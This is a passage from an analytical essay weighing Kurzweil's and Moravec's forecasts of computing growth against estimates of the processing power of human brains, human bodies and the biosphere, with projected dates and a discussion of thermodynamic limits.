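Kurzweil answers these limits with his "law of accelerating returns". It holds that each technology follows an S-curve of slow growth, rapid growth and then a plateau, and that another technology takes over before growth stops. Computing has passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to reach the integrated circuit. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

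A simple model underlies the law. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to V. Then

dW/dt ∝ W,

so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt ∝ N × W and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This is the "double" exponential. (The last formula in Kurzweil's derivation is milder than this, since it has t² in the exponent, but the equation does lead to a double exponential.)

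The model depends on each unit of computing always adding the same amount of knowledge. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, knowledge might instead grow at a rate proportional to the square root of V rather than to V itself. With constant spending, W would then grow only as the square of time, and its doubling time would keep increasing.

Recent data look more like this than like Kurzweil's model. Spending on AI chips rose 16-fold in under three years. In the model, that should have made price-performance grow faster, but its doubling time has lengthened from one year when Kurzweil was writing to 1.7 years.

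A defender of Kurzweil could reply that the most important feedback has barely begun. Forethought describes one loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Either could greatly speed up growth, but Forethought expects both to level off as they approach physical limits. It also describes a software loop, which could make each operation accomplish more but would not increase the number of operations per second.

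Past technologies give Kurzweil some support. More than half of the efficiency gain since 1950 came from something other than miniaturization, and price-performance has kept growing exponentially since 2019, though more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. But four changes of technology are few to base a law on. All of them took place far above the Landauer bound, so none had to overcome the limit that the next few will approach.

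Stacking circuits in three dimensions saves space and shortens the wires, but most of the improvement in energy efficiency would have to come from better devices. Kurzweil wrote that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuits would be a million times more powerful than the human brain, or 2 × 10²² calculations per second by his estimate of the brain's computing power. If each calculation took as much energy as a FLOP on today's chips, the cubic inch would need 2 gigawatts, slightly more than all of OpenAI's computers used at the end of 2025. At Forethought's limit for irreversible computing, it would need about 670 watts, roughly as much as one H100.

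Critics also argue that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that colonize a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that the resources behind technological progress are relatively unbounded, because each generation of tools helps to build the next and people keep inventing new designs. This answer is reasonable for ideas, but it does not apply to money or energy, which account for most of the recent growth in AI. Another 16-fold rise in spending on AI chips would bring it to nearly $1 trillion a quarter, roughly 3 per cent of the world's economic output, and a further 16-fold rise would bring it to about half of that output.

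Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit computing, but he expected it to stay well below that limit during this century and to face it "within a couple of centuries". Laughlin projects that computers will reach the Landauer bound in 2073. If the supercomputer trend lasts that long, irreversible computers will reach one physical limit this century, and continuing exponential growth after that will require either reversible computing or a rapidly growing supply of power.

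## The computing power of human brains

The 2016 calculation uses a figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second for each brain. Most other estimates for one brain lie between 10¹² and 10²¹. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, the choice of estimate can move the date when it matches that of all human brains by about 45 years.

The estimates differ mainly because some count events in neurons, the brain's signalling cells, while others count the computer operations that would do the same job.

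### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec began with a part of the nervous system that robot engineers had already learned to imitate. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion before the image goes to the brain. About a million nerve fibres carry the results, one for each patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

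100 instructions × 10⁶ detections × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling up the estimate for the retina by volume gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain, or about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The figure for the retina is based on working programs, but scaling it up to the brain is much less certain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls getting 10¹² in the 1970s by counting switching operations, and 10¹³ in the 1980s by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. Moravec later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger, and this raised the estimate to 10¹⁴. The 1998 paper puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by those numbers would give only 10¹².

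Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec assigned to a human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess. But nobody has measured the fraction, and assuming a different one would support a different estimate of the brain's power equally well.

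Moravec's figure equals 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He accepts that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time.

### Counting signals between neurons

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, by the number of signals each one handles per second. Kurzweil assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The 2016 calculation uses the same number of connections but half the firing rate. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* assumes up to 10,000 connections per neuron and gets 10¹⁷, then reduces this to 10¹⁶ because the brain doesn't always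 run at full capacity.

These firing rates are probably much too high. A rate of 200 per second reflects how quickly a connection can reset, not how often it is used on average. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the average at 0.1 to 2 signals per second. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ signals per second. At these rates, the 2016 calculation's figure for the brain would have been 50 to 1,000 times lower.

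Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, avoided the firing rate by starting from the brain's energy use. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a nerve impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges the fibre's membrane, which acts as a capacitor of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads at 0.11 volts. The energy is ½CV², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which Merkle allowed 10 for computation:

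10 watts ÷ (5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses along a signal's path. People can recognize an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row, while the signal travels about 100 millimetres. That suggests one synapse per millimetre, so the brain performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second. The true number is probably lower, since thicker fibres and fibres without a sheath use more energy. Merkle's estimate based on the retina was 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and he concluded that the brain's power was between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶.

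AI Impacts intended its count, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), to measure communication, which can limit a large computer more than arithmetic does. In the TEPS benchmark, a computer searches a huge random network, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. AI Impacts treats a signal crossing a synapse as the equivalent in a brain. In November 2014 the best supercomputer reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the low end of AI Impacts' range for one brain.

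AI Impacts has also converted this range into 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, using the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS in a few computers, which is about 600 FLOPs per link. This ratio reflects how much faster those machines did arithmetic than they moved data, not how many FLOPs a synapse does. The result is therefore the computing power of a supercomputer that could keep up with the brain's signals.

Counting smaller events gives larger totals. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that neurons or synapses fire 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ times per second. They get about 10¹⁹ if they count each time a neurotransmitter, a molecule that carries a signal across a synapse, binds to its target. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing what the brain's regions do. For simulating the important details of every neuron and connection,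 it gives 10¹⁹, based on 1,000 calculations per signal.

### How much would be enough

The most thorough review is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after talks with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software. This is easier to answer than how many FLOP/s a brain "equals". Carlsmith compares it to estimating how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job as a steel one, even though the steel bridge doesn't equal any particular number of bricks.

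Carlsmith finds it plausible that matching the human brain's performance at tasks takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The range comes mainly from modelling the brain's mechanisms, with weak support from artificial systems that do part of the brain's work. For example, a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed about 10⁸ calculations per second, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons.

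The Landauer bound sets a rough ceiling on the brain's computing power. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases 10 bits, as Forethought assumes, the ceiling is 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more computing power than such a bound allows, but does not consider the argument conclusive.

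These numbers could still be badly wrong. Carlsmith points out that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and neuroscientists have had a map of their wiring since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

Copying a brain in detail could take far more computing power than matching its abilities. Carlsmith cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

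| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second, one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | instructions in an efficient program | 10¹⁴ |
| AI Impacts | signals at synapses, 0.1 to 2 per second each | 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle, from energy | nerve impulses, converted to synapse operations | at most 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2016 calculation | signals at synapses, 100 per second each | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | signals at synapses, 200 per second each | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
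| Lloyd and Reilly | firings of neurons or synapses | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ |
| Lloyd and Reilly | neurotransmitter binding | about 10¹⁹ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed simulation | calculations, 1,000 per signal | 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith | FLOPs sufficient for the brain's tasks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, central figure 10¹⁵ |

The firing rates behind these figures differ by a factor of up to 2,000, and the computation assigned to each signal differs by a factor of 1,000. These differences can also cancel out. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses that each handle one signal per second would still need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s if each signal took 100 FLOPs to reproduce. So the 2016 figure may be about right even though its firing rate is too high.

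Carlsmith's range is the best one to compare with computers because it is already in FLOP/s and concerns the same tasks. The 2016 figure is within this range, at ten times the central value.

### When one machine matches one brain

Forecasters have dated three different milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- **One machine matches one brain**, whatever the machine costs.
- **A $1,000 computer matches one brain.**
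- **All the world's computers together match all human brains.**

Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of a brain's computing power and would be more than powerful enough to match one a decade later. By his own estimate of that power, he was correct, since the Foresight Institute rated a $30 million IBM Blue Gene supercomputer at over 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2007.

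Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match a brain by 2010, and repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). This was slightly too early for the figure of 2 × 10¹⁶, as the fastest supercomputer of 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By 2020, however, Japan's Fugaku had a capacity of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above even the top of Carlsmith's range.

A single chip now meets some of the estimates. The H100's peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second is 20 times Moravec's figure and twice Carlsmith's central one. Five H100s match the 2016 figure and 50 match the top of Carlsmith's range. Even 10²¹ operations per second would take 500,000 H100s. The 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could power well over a million, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment.

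Memory is harder to match. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding that much would take about 1,250 chips. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so he regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

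### When $1,000 buys one brain

Moravec cared more about price than about the largest machines, because nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do. In the 1998 paper he expected suitable cheap machines in the 2020s, and in his 2004 account he expected a $1,000 one in about 2030.

Kurzweil predicted earlier dates but later postponed them. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he expected a personal neural computer to match the brain in 2012, about 20 years after he wrote. He assumed that such computers would become 1,000 times more powerful every seven and a half years. In a 2001 essay, he expected personal computers to match the brain around 2020, although the essay's formula gave 2023 for a $1,000 machine.

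At late-2025 prices, $1,000 buys chips that perform 1.7 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second. Moravec's forecast has already come true if an 8-bit operation counts as an instruction. If we instead divide by eight to convert to 64-bit operations and compare the result with 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, it is still about a factor of two short. Either way, a date around 2030 looks good for a forecast made in the 1990s.

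Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too optimistic by about a hundredfold. Switching to simpler operations would not make it accurate, because his projections after 2000 already assumed the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 worth of AI chips will reach Carlsmith's central figure in about 2030, the 2016 figure in about 2036, and the top of Carlsmith's range in about 2041. A complete computer costs more than its chips, so a $1,000 computer would reach these figures somewhat later.

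### When all computers match all brains

Kurzweil's own date for matching all human brains was earlier than the mid-2040s date in the 2016 text, because 2045 was the date for the billionfold gain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument with page references. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then add

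(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second,

which is Kurzweil's figure for all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ by itself, and a year's production would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. Kurzweil set the singularity at that point. AI Impacts asks why a billionfold excess should be the threshold, when matching all brains every year in the early 2030s might already be disruptive enough.

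The world is well behind this schedule. AI chips added about 2.7 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second in 2025, and yearly production would have to grow almost 4,000-fold to reach 10²⁶. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that would happen in about 2034, only slightly behind schedule. But if price-performance keeps improving at its present pace, reaching 10²⁶ by then would require spending to rise about 100-fold, to about a fifth of the world's economic output. If production instead doubled every 18 months, it would reach 10²⁶ a year in about 2043.

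Kurzweil also predicted that $1,000 of computing would match all human brains combined in 2049. If price-performance continues to improve at its rate since 2016, this would not happen until the 2090s.

Moravec's paper gives no date for when computers will match all human brains combined, but we can calculate one from any estimate for a single brain and the world population of about 8.3 billion. The table assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months, starting from either the 2016 calculation's 10¹⁹ operations per second or the roughly 10²³ 8-bit operations per second that AI chips can perform in late 2026.

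| One brain | All brains | Date from the 2016 level | Date from AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 8 × 10²² | 2035 | passed |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 8 × 10²³ | 2040 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2045 | 2036 |
| 10¹⁶ (2016 calculation) | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2050 | 2041 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2055 | 2046 |
| 10¹⁹ (neurotransmitter binding) | 8 × 10²⁸ | 2065 | 2056 |
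| 10²¹ (Carlsmith: under 10 per cent likely to need more) | 8 × 10³⁰ | 2075 | 2066 |

With the 2016 inputs, Carlsmith's central estimate gives a date of 2045, so the mid-2040s date is reasonable, though not for the reason given in the 2016 text. Starting from today's AI chips, Carlsmith's range gives dates from now to 2046. Converting the chips' capacity to 64-bit operations would make those dates four and a half years later, but a synapse is unlikely to need 64 bits of precision.

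### Is the brain close to the Landauer bound?

If the brain is already about as efficient as a computer can be, computers that catch up with it will have little efficiency left to gain. Jacob Cannell argued for this view in online essays, against the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to three of Cannell's arguments:

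- **Reliability.** Cannell argued that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt (eV), some 50 times the Landauer bound of about 0.02 eV. The reply is that a device can store a bit with that much energy and recover most of it on erasure, so only the bound itself has to become heat.
- **Analog signals.** Synapses work with continuously varying signals, and Cannell estimated that multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way takes about 6,000 eV. A digital circuit could in principle do it for less than 0.32 eV.
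- **Wiring.** Cannell counted the energy lost in sending signals along wires. But moving a bit doesn't erase it and so has no minimum cost, and light or superconducting wires could carry signals with very little loss.

The reply is right about the physics. In the discussion below it, Cannell limited the claim to conventional irreversible computers, the kind that people know how to build, and agreed that the wording should have made this clear. The claim is more plausible as one about engineering, and the experiment on silicon memory cells gives some support to the point about reliability.

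Whether conventional computers can become more energy-efficient than the brain depends on how much the brain computes. At 20 watts and Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 18 times as many as an H100. Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS, about 200 times the efficiency of present chips, would then be at least ten times the brain's efficiency. If the brain instead performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it is about 1,800 times as efficient as an H100, and CMOS chips would probably never catch up.

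The dispute matters most for the dates after 2051. On the 2016 inputs, ten billion brains use about 200 gigawatts, and computing has to grow another 10⁷-fold to reach the biosphere's figure in 2085. If efficiency stopped at the brain's level, computers would then need 2 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than ten times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If efficiency instead rose to Forethought's limit for irreversible computers, about 60,000 times the brain's efficiency on these inputs, they would need about 33 terawatts, less than twice humanity's present energy supply.

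## The computing power of human bodies and the biosphere

After human brains, the next benchmarks are the computing power of all human bodies and that of the biosphere. Scientists disagree about how much of the chemistry of life, such as growth, repair and photosynthesis, counts as computing, and their estimates for the biosphere range from about 3 × 10²⁹ to 10⁴¹ operations per second.

### How a cell computes

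Cells store information in long DNA molecules, as a sequence of units called bases. There are four kinds of base, so each one can hold two bits. A cell copies all of its DNA before it divides. Between divisions, it transcribes parts of the DNA into RNA, a similar molecule that serves as a working copy. Structures called ribosomes then build proteins by joining amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, in the order the RNA specifies.

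In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) count a biological process as a computation if it is reliable and repeatable, especially if it clearly works like a digital operation. Protein building qualifies because a given RNA yields the same protein almost every time. Cells also compute in less obvious ways, such as when a bacterium steers towards food, but those operations are much harder to count.

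*Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) uses a far broader unit, the bio-op, which is any elementary molecular change with a biological function. Examples include forming or breaking a chemical bond, absorbing a photon in photosynthesis, and releasing a neurotransmitter in the brain.

The two definitions give very different totals. To copy one base, a cell uses about 12 molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, and splitting each one breaks a bond. Copying a base therefore counts as one operation under the narrow definition but as at least a dozen bio-ops.

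### Copying DNA and building proteins

Greg Laughlin made one of the lowest estimates, in the magazine Nautilus. Living things produce about 10¹⁸ grams of new biomass a year. If a cell weighs a nanogram, that is 10²⁷ new cells, each with about a billion base pairs to copy. (DNA has two strands, so its bases come in pairs.) Laughlin counts each copied pair as about 10 bit operations:

10²⁷ cells × 10⁹ base pairs × 10 bit operations ÷ (3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations per second.

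When Laughlin wrote, the world's computers took about a year to perform that many. At the growth rate of the time, Laughlin expected them to match the biosphere in just over 20 years, which implies a doubling about every ten months.

Other estimates start from the amount of DNA on Earth. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, multiplied the number of cells in each group of organisms by the average size of their genomes. The 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar microbes hold about 1.6 × 10³⁷ base pairs. Plants have far fewer cells but much larger genomes, and hold about 3.6 × 10³⁷. The total for all life is 5.3 × 10³⁷ (± 3.6 × 10³⁷) base pairs. A separate estimate based on the amount of organic carbon on Earth gives almost the same total.

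The 2016 calculation uses the same number of bacteria but rounds the total DNA to 10³⁷ bases. It assumes that each cell copies its DNA every 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, so 10³¹ bases are copied per second. It also assumes that copying DNA makes up 1 per cent of a cell's metabolism. Multiplying by 100 to include the rest gives 10³³ operations per second, the figure used to derive the date of 2085.

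Both assumptions look generous. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that all life weighs about 2 × 10¹² tonnes. If it grows by 10¹² tonnes a year, as Laughlin assumes, the average cell is replaced about every two years, which is some 60 times longer than 12 days. The implied energy use is also high. By Kempes and colleagues' figure for the energy per base, copying 10³¹ bases per second takes about 10 terawatts. If that were 1 per cent of metabolism, life would run on about 1,000 terawatts, which is at the top of Lloyd and Reilly's range for the energy that photosynthesis captures.

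Landenmark and colleagues also estimated the biosphere's processing speed, which is far higher. An enzyme that transcribes DNA into RNA processes about 30 bases per second. Multiplying this rate by the amount of DNA on Earth gives about 10³⁹ nucleotide operations (transcriptions of one base) per second. They present this as the potential speed if all DNA were active at once, and say the fraction actually active is unknown. Their abstract gives only a very cautious minimum of 10²⁴.

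The potential speed is physically impossible. A single enzyme processes 30 bases per second, so the multiplication assumes an enzyme on every base, but a real enzyme covers dozens of bases. There would also not be enough energy. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, calculate that 10³⁹ operations per second would take about 10²⁰ watts. That is about 1,000 times the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs, and a million times the roughly 100 terawatts that they cite as life's total power use.

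Scharf and Witkowski infer that only 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ of all DNA is in use at any moment, based on the power that microbes use where energy is scarce. This lowers the limit to between 10³⁰ and 10³² operations per second. The limit may be too low for more active organisms, such as growing plants, but even if all 100 terawatts went into transcription, the rate could reach only about 10³³ operations per second.

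Kempes and colleagues get similar results with a different method. They use data for the slowest-growing bacteria to estimate that the biosphere copies 2.5 × 10²⁹ bases and adds 1.9 × 10³⁰ amino acids to proteins every second. The totals would be many orders of magnitude higher if all bacteria grew as fast as they can, but much of the life on Earth hardly grows.

### Counting chemical bonds

Lloyd and Reilly avoid counting cells by starting from sunlight. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts reach Earth, of which 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ are available to living things after reflection and absorption. Photosynthesis captures 1 to 3 per cent of that as chemical energy, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts. Cells then spend this energy on making and breaking bonds. A strong (covalent) bond has an energy of 1 to 3 electronvolts (eV), and the weaker hydrogen bonds have about a tenth of that. The low end of the range is therefore

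10¹⁴ watts ÷ (1 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) ≈ 6 × 10³² bio-ops per second,

and the high end, with 10¹⁵ watts and 0.1 eV per bond, is 6 × 10³⁴. Lloyd and Reilly round these to 10³³ and 10³⁵.

The low end agrees with the 2016 calculation partly by luck. The 2016 calculation assumes that copying DNA accounts for 1 per cent of metabolism. At Laughlin's rate of copying, it would use only about 30 gigawatts, or 0.03 per cent of the energy captured at the low end. The 2016 calculation overestimates how often cells copy their DNA and underestimates how much else they do, so the errors partly cancel out.

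Lloyd and Reilly's method divides the power of the biosphere by the energy of a typical chemical bond, so the result measures how much chemistry life does, regardless of what that chemistry achieves.

### All human bodies

A person uses about 100 watts. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that 1 to 10 per cent of this goes directly into bio-ops, at 0.1 to 1 eV each, and conclude that one body performs 10²⁰ to 10²² bio-ops per second. Their inputs give a lower range, from 6 × 10¹⁸ per second (1 watt at 1 eV per bio-op) to 6 × 10²⁰ (10 watts at 0.1 eV).

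Counting all 100 watts gives 6 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²¹, which fits the published range better. Doing so is also more consistent with the biosphere estimate, which counts all the energy that photosynthesis captures without subtracting any for inefficiency.

Multiplying the published range by 8.3 billion people gives about 10³⁰ to 10³² bio-ops per second for all human bodies. On the 2016 trend, computers would reach that level between 2071 and 2081. The stated inputs imply a lower range, which computers would reach between 2064 and 2074.

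These dates are 20 to 30 years after the one for brains, but much of the gap comes from the change of unit. The 2051 date for brains counts signals between neurons. If we instead count each binding of a neurotransmitter, which is one bio-op, computers match all brains in about 2065, only 6 to 16 years before they match all bodies.

Lloyd and Reilly also wrote that one human being has more processing power than all the world's data centres. That was plausible given their estimate for all the world's computers, but today's AI chips together perform roughly 10²³ 8-bit operations per second, ten times the top of the range for a human body.

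The gap between human bodies and the biosphere is about a factor of 1,000 in Lloyd and Reilly's figures. We can check it in two ways:

- **By power.** At 100 watts each, 8.3 billion people use 0.83 terawatts. The biosphere's 100 to 1,000 terawatts are about 120 to 1,200 times as much.
- **By weight.** If people weigh 50 kilograms on average, humanity weighs about 400 million tonnes. Landenmark and colleagues' total for all life is about 5,000 times as much.

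The gap by weight is larger because people use about 2 watts per kilogram, while the average for all life is 0.05 to 0.5, since much of the world's biomass is wood. Power is the better guide to bio-ops, but the choice of measure makes little difference to the dates. Computing power that doubles every 18 months would grow 120-fold in 10 years and 5,000-fold in 18.

### Light pulses in protein fibres

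The highest estimate comes from the physicist Philip Kurian's *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025), which counts operations in the protein fibres that give cells their shape. These fibres contain many molecules of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. When many tryptophans share a single photon, they can emit it together much faster than one could alone, an effect called superradiance. Kurian and colleagues have measured signs of this in protein fibres at room temperature.

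Kurian puts the upper limit for a bundle of fibres at about 10¹³ operations per second, about ten billion times the limit for a neuron sending ordinary signals. The total for the biosphere covers all organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and fungi. These organisms contain about 465 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 5 × 10²⁶ cells at a nanogram of carbon each. With 100 fibres per cell, this gives about 10⁴¹ operations per second, compared with Kurian's estimate of 10²⁵ for all animal neurons.

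This is an upper limit on speed that cells cannot come close to for long. Each ultraviolet photon carries about 4.4 eV. If every operation used up one photon, 10⁴¹ operations per second would take 7 × 10²² watts, or about 400,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Kurian calculates that a single human brain working at the maximum rate would exchange up to 10⁵ watts with its surroundings, which is 5,000 times the power a brain uses. The experiments also do not show whether cells use the light pulses to process information.

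Lloyd and Reilly wrote their paper after trying to check Kurian's results and getting "rather different numbers". They count only the energy that goes into changing bonds, and get 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² operations over the history of life. Kurian's total is 10⁶⁰, or 10⁴⁰ counting only neurons. (Multiplying 10⁴¹ operations per second by the age of the Earth gives only about 10⁵⁸.) Lloyd and Reilly say that Kurian's lower total counts superradiant photons and that the higher one assumes all the mass of living things becomes energy for computing. In Kurian's published paper, however, the lower total comes from neurons and the higher one from superradiance.

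Kurian also estimates that computers would need about 160 years of Moore's law to match the 10⁶⁰ operations, if their power doubles every two years. This estimate compares totals over all of history instead of rates, and it starts from a deliberate overestimate of ten billion computers that each perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. Kurian calculates that quantum computers could match the total in 14 years once they have effective error correction. That figure assumes "double" exponential growth, which Kurian calls a gross approximation.

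### Dates for the biosphere

The table dates each estimate on the 2016 trend, with its doubling every 18 months.

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second | Date of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempes and colleagues | bases copied | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 2068 |
| Laughlin in Nautilus | bit operations in copying DNA | 3 × 10²⁹ | 2068 |
| Kempes and colleagues | amino acids added to proteins | 1.9 × 10³⁰ | 2072 |
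| Scharf and Witkowski | bases transcribed, upper limit | 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2071 to 2081 |
| 2016 calculation | copying DNA, scaled up to all metabolism | 10³³ | 2086 |
| Lloyd and Reilly | bio-ops | 10³³ to 10³⁵ | 2086 to 2096 |
| Landenmark and colleagues | bases transcribed if all DNA were active | 10³⁹ | 2116 |
| Kurian | operations in protein fibres, upper limit | 10⁴¹ | 2126 |

Laughlin's estimate and that of Landenmark and colleagues differ by nearly ten orders of magnitude, or almost 50 years of Moore's law growth. Including Kurian's estimate widens the range by another ten years. Starting from the AI chips of late 2026 instead of the 2016 level would move every date about nine years earlier.

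The two highest estimates describe what living matter could do if energy were no constraint, so they are poor targets for a forecast. The other estimates span between five and six orders of magnitude, or about 28 years of extrapolated growth, mostly because they use different units. Laughlin's estimate of the rate at which DNA is copied amounts to about 4 × 10²⁹ bio-ops per second, at a dozen bio-ops per base. That is less than 0.05 per cent of Lloyd and Reilly's lowest total, but the two estimates are compatible because Lloyd and Reilly also count all the other chemistry of life.

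### Is a bond change a computation?

There is good reason to doubt that bio-ops and computer operations belong on the same scale. A general-purpose computer can run a chess program or a weather forecast, but nobody can reprogram the reactions in an oak leaf to do anything other than keep the leaf alive.

Wolpert (2018), in *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, calculates the least energy that an organism needs to turn what it senses into an action, and divides it into "labor" and "computation". Labor includes making and breaking bonds, while the energy for computation depends only on the change in entropy, as the Landauer bound does. On this view, a count of bond changes mostly measures labor.

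Scharf and Witkowski draw a similar distinction. They write that making a molecule of ATP is arguably not an informational process, even though cells need ATP to compute. Lloyd and Reilly count making ATP as a bio-op.

Lloyd and Reilly could reply that ordinary counts of computer operations also include the many operations a processor uses to move data and keep track of its own work. Bio-ops also exclude chemistry with no biological function, such as the rusting of iron.

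But if every bond change in a cell counts as an operation, every transistor switch in a computer should count too. Lloyd and Reilly define a computer's logical operation as the switching of a transistor, yet they credit each processor with only 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ operations per second. A modern chip has billions of transistors and runs billions of clock cycles per second, so its transistors switch far more often than that. At Ho and colleagues' figure of 30 to 3,000 switching transistors per 4-bit FLOP, counting every switch would make the date for matching the biosphere's bio-ops 7 to 17 years earlier.

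The other consistent choice is to count only the steps in cells that work like digital operations. Choosing one of 20 amino acids takes about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), so Kempes and colleagues' rate of protein building comes to about 8 × 10³⁰ bits per second. Computers would match this in about 2075 on the 2016 trend, a decade before the date in the 2016 text.

Even this narrower count may be incomplete. The biologist Denis Noble (2017) asks whether organisms pass on all their information in digital form or whether analogue information also matters. If it does, counting bases or amino acids cannot capture all the information a cell handles.

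### How efficient cells are

Cells perform their digital steps with remarkably little energy. Kempes and colleagues compared the energy that a ribosome uses with the least that any physical process would need to write the same protein. They started from a mixture in which all 20 amino acids are equally common. Picking out the right one each time lowers the entropy by k ln 20, so the minimum is

kT ln 20 ≈ 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per amino acid.

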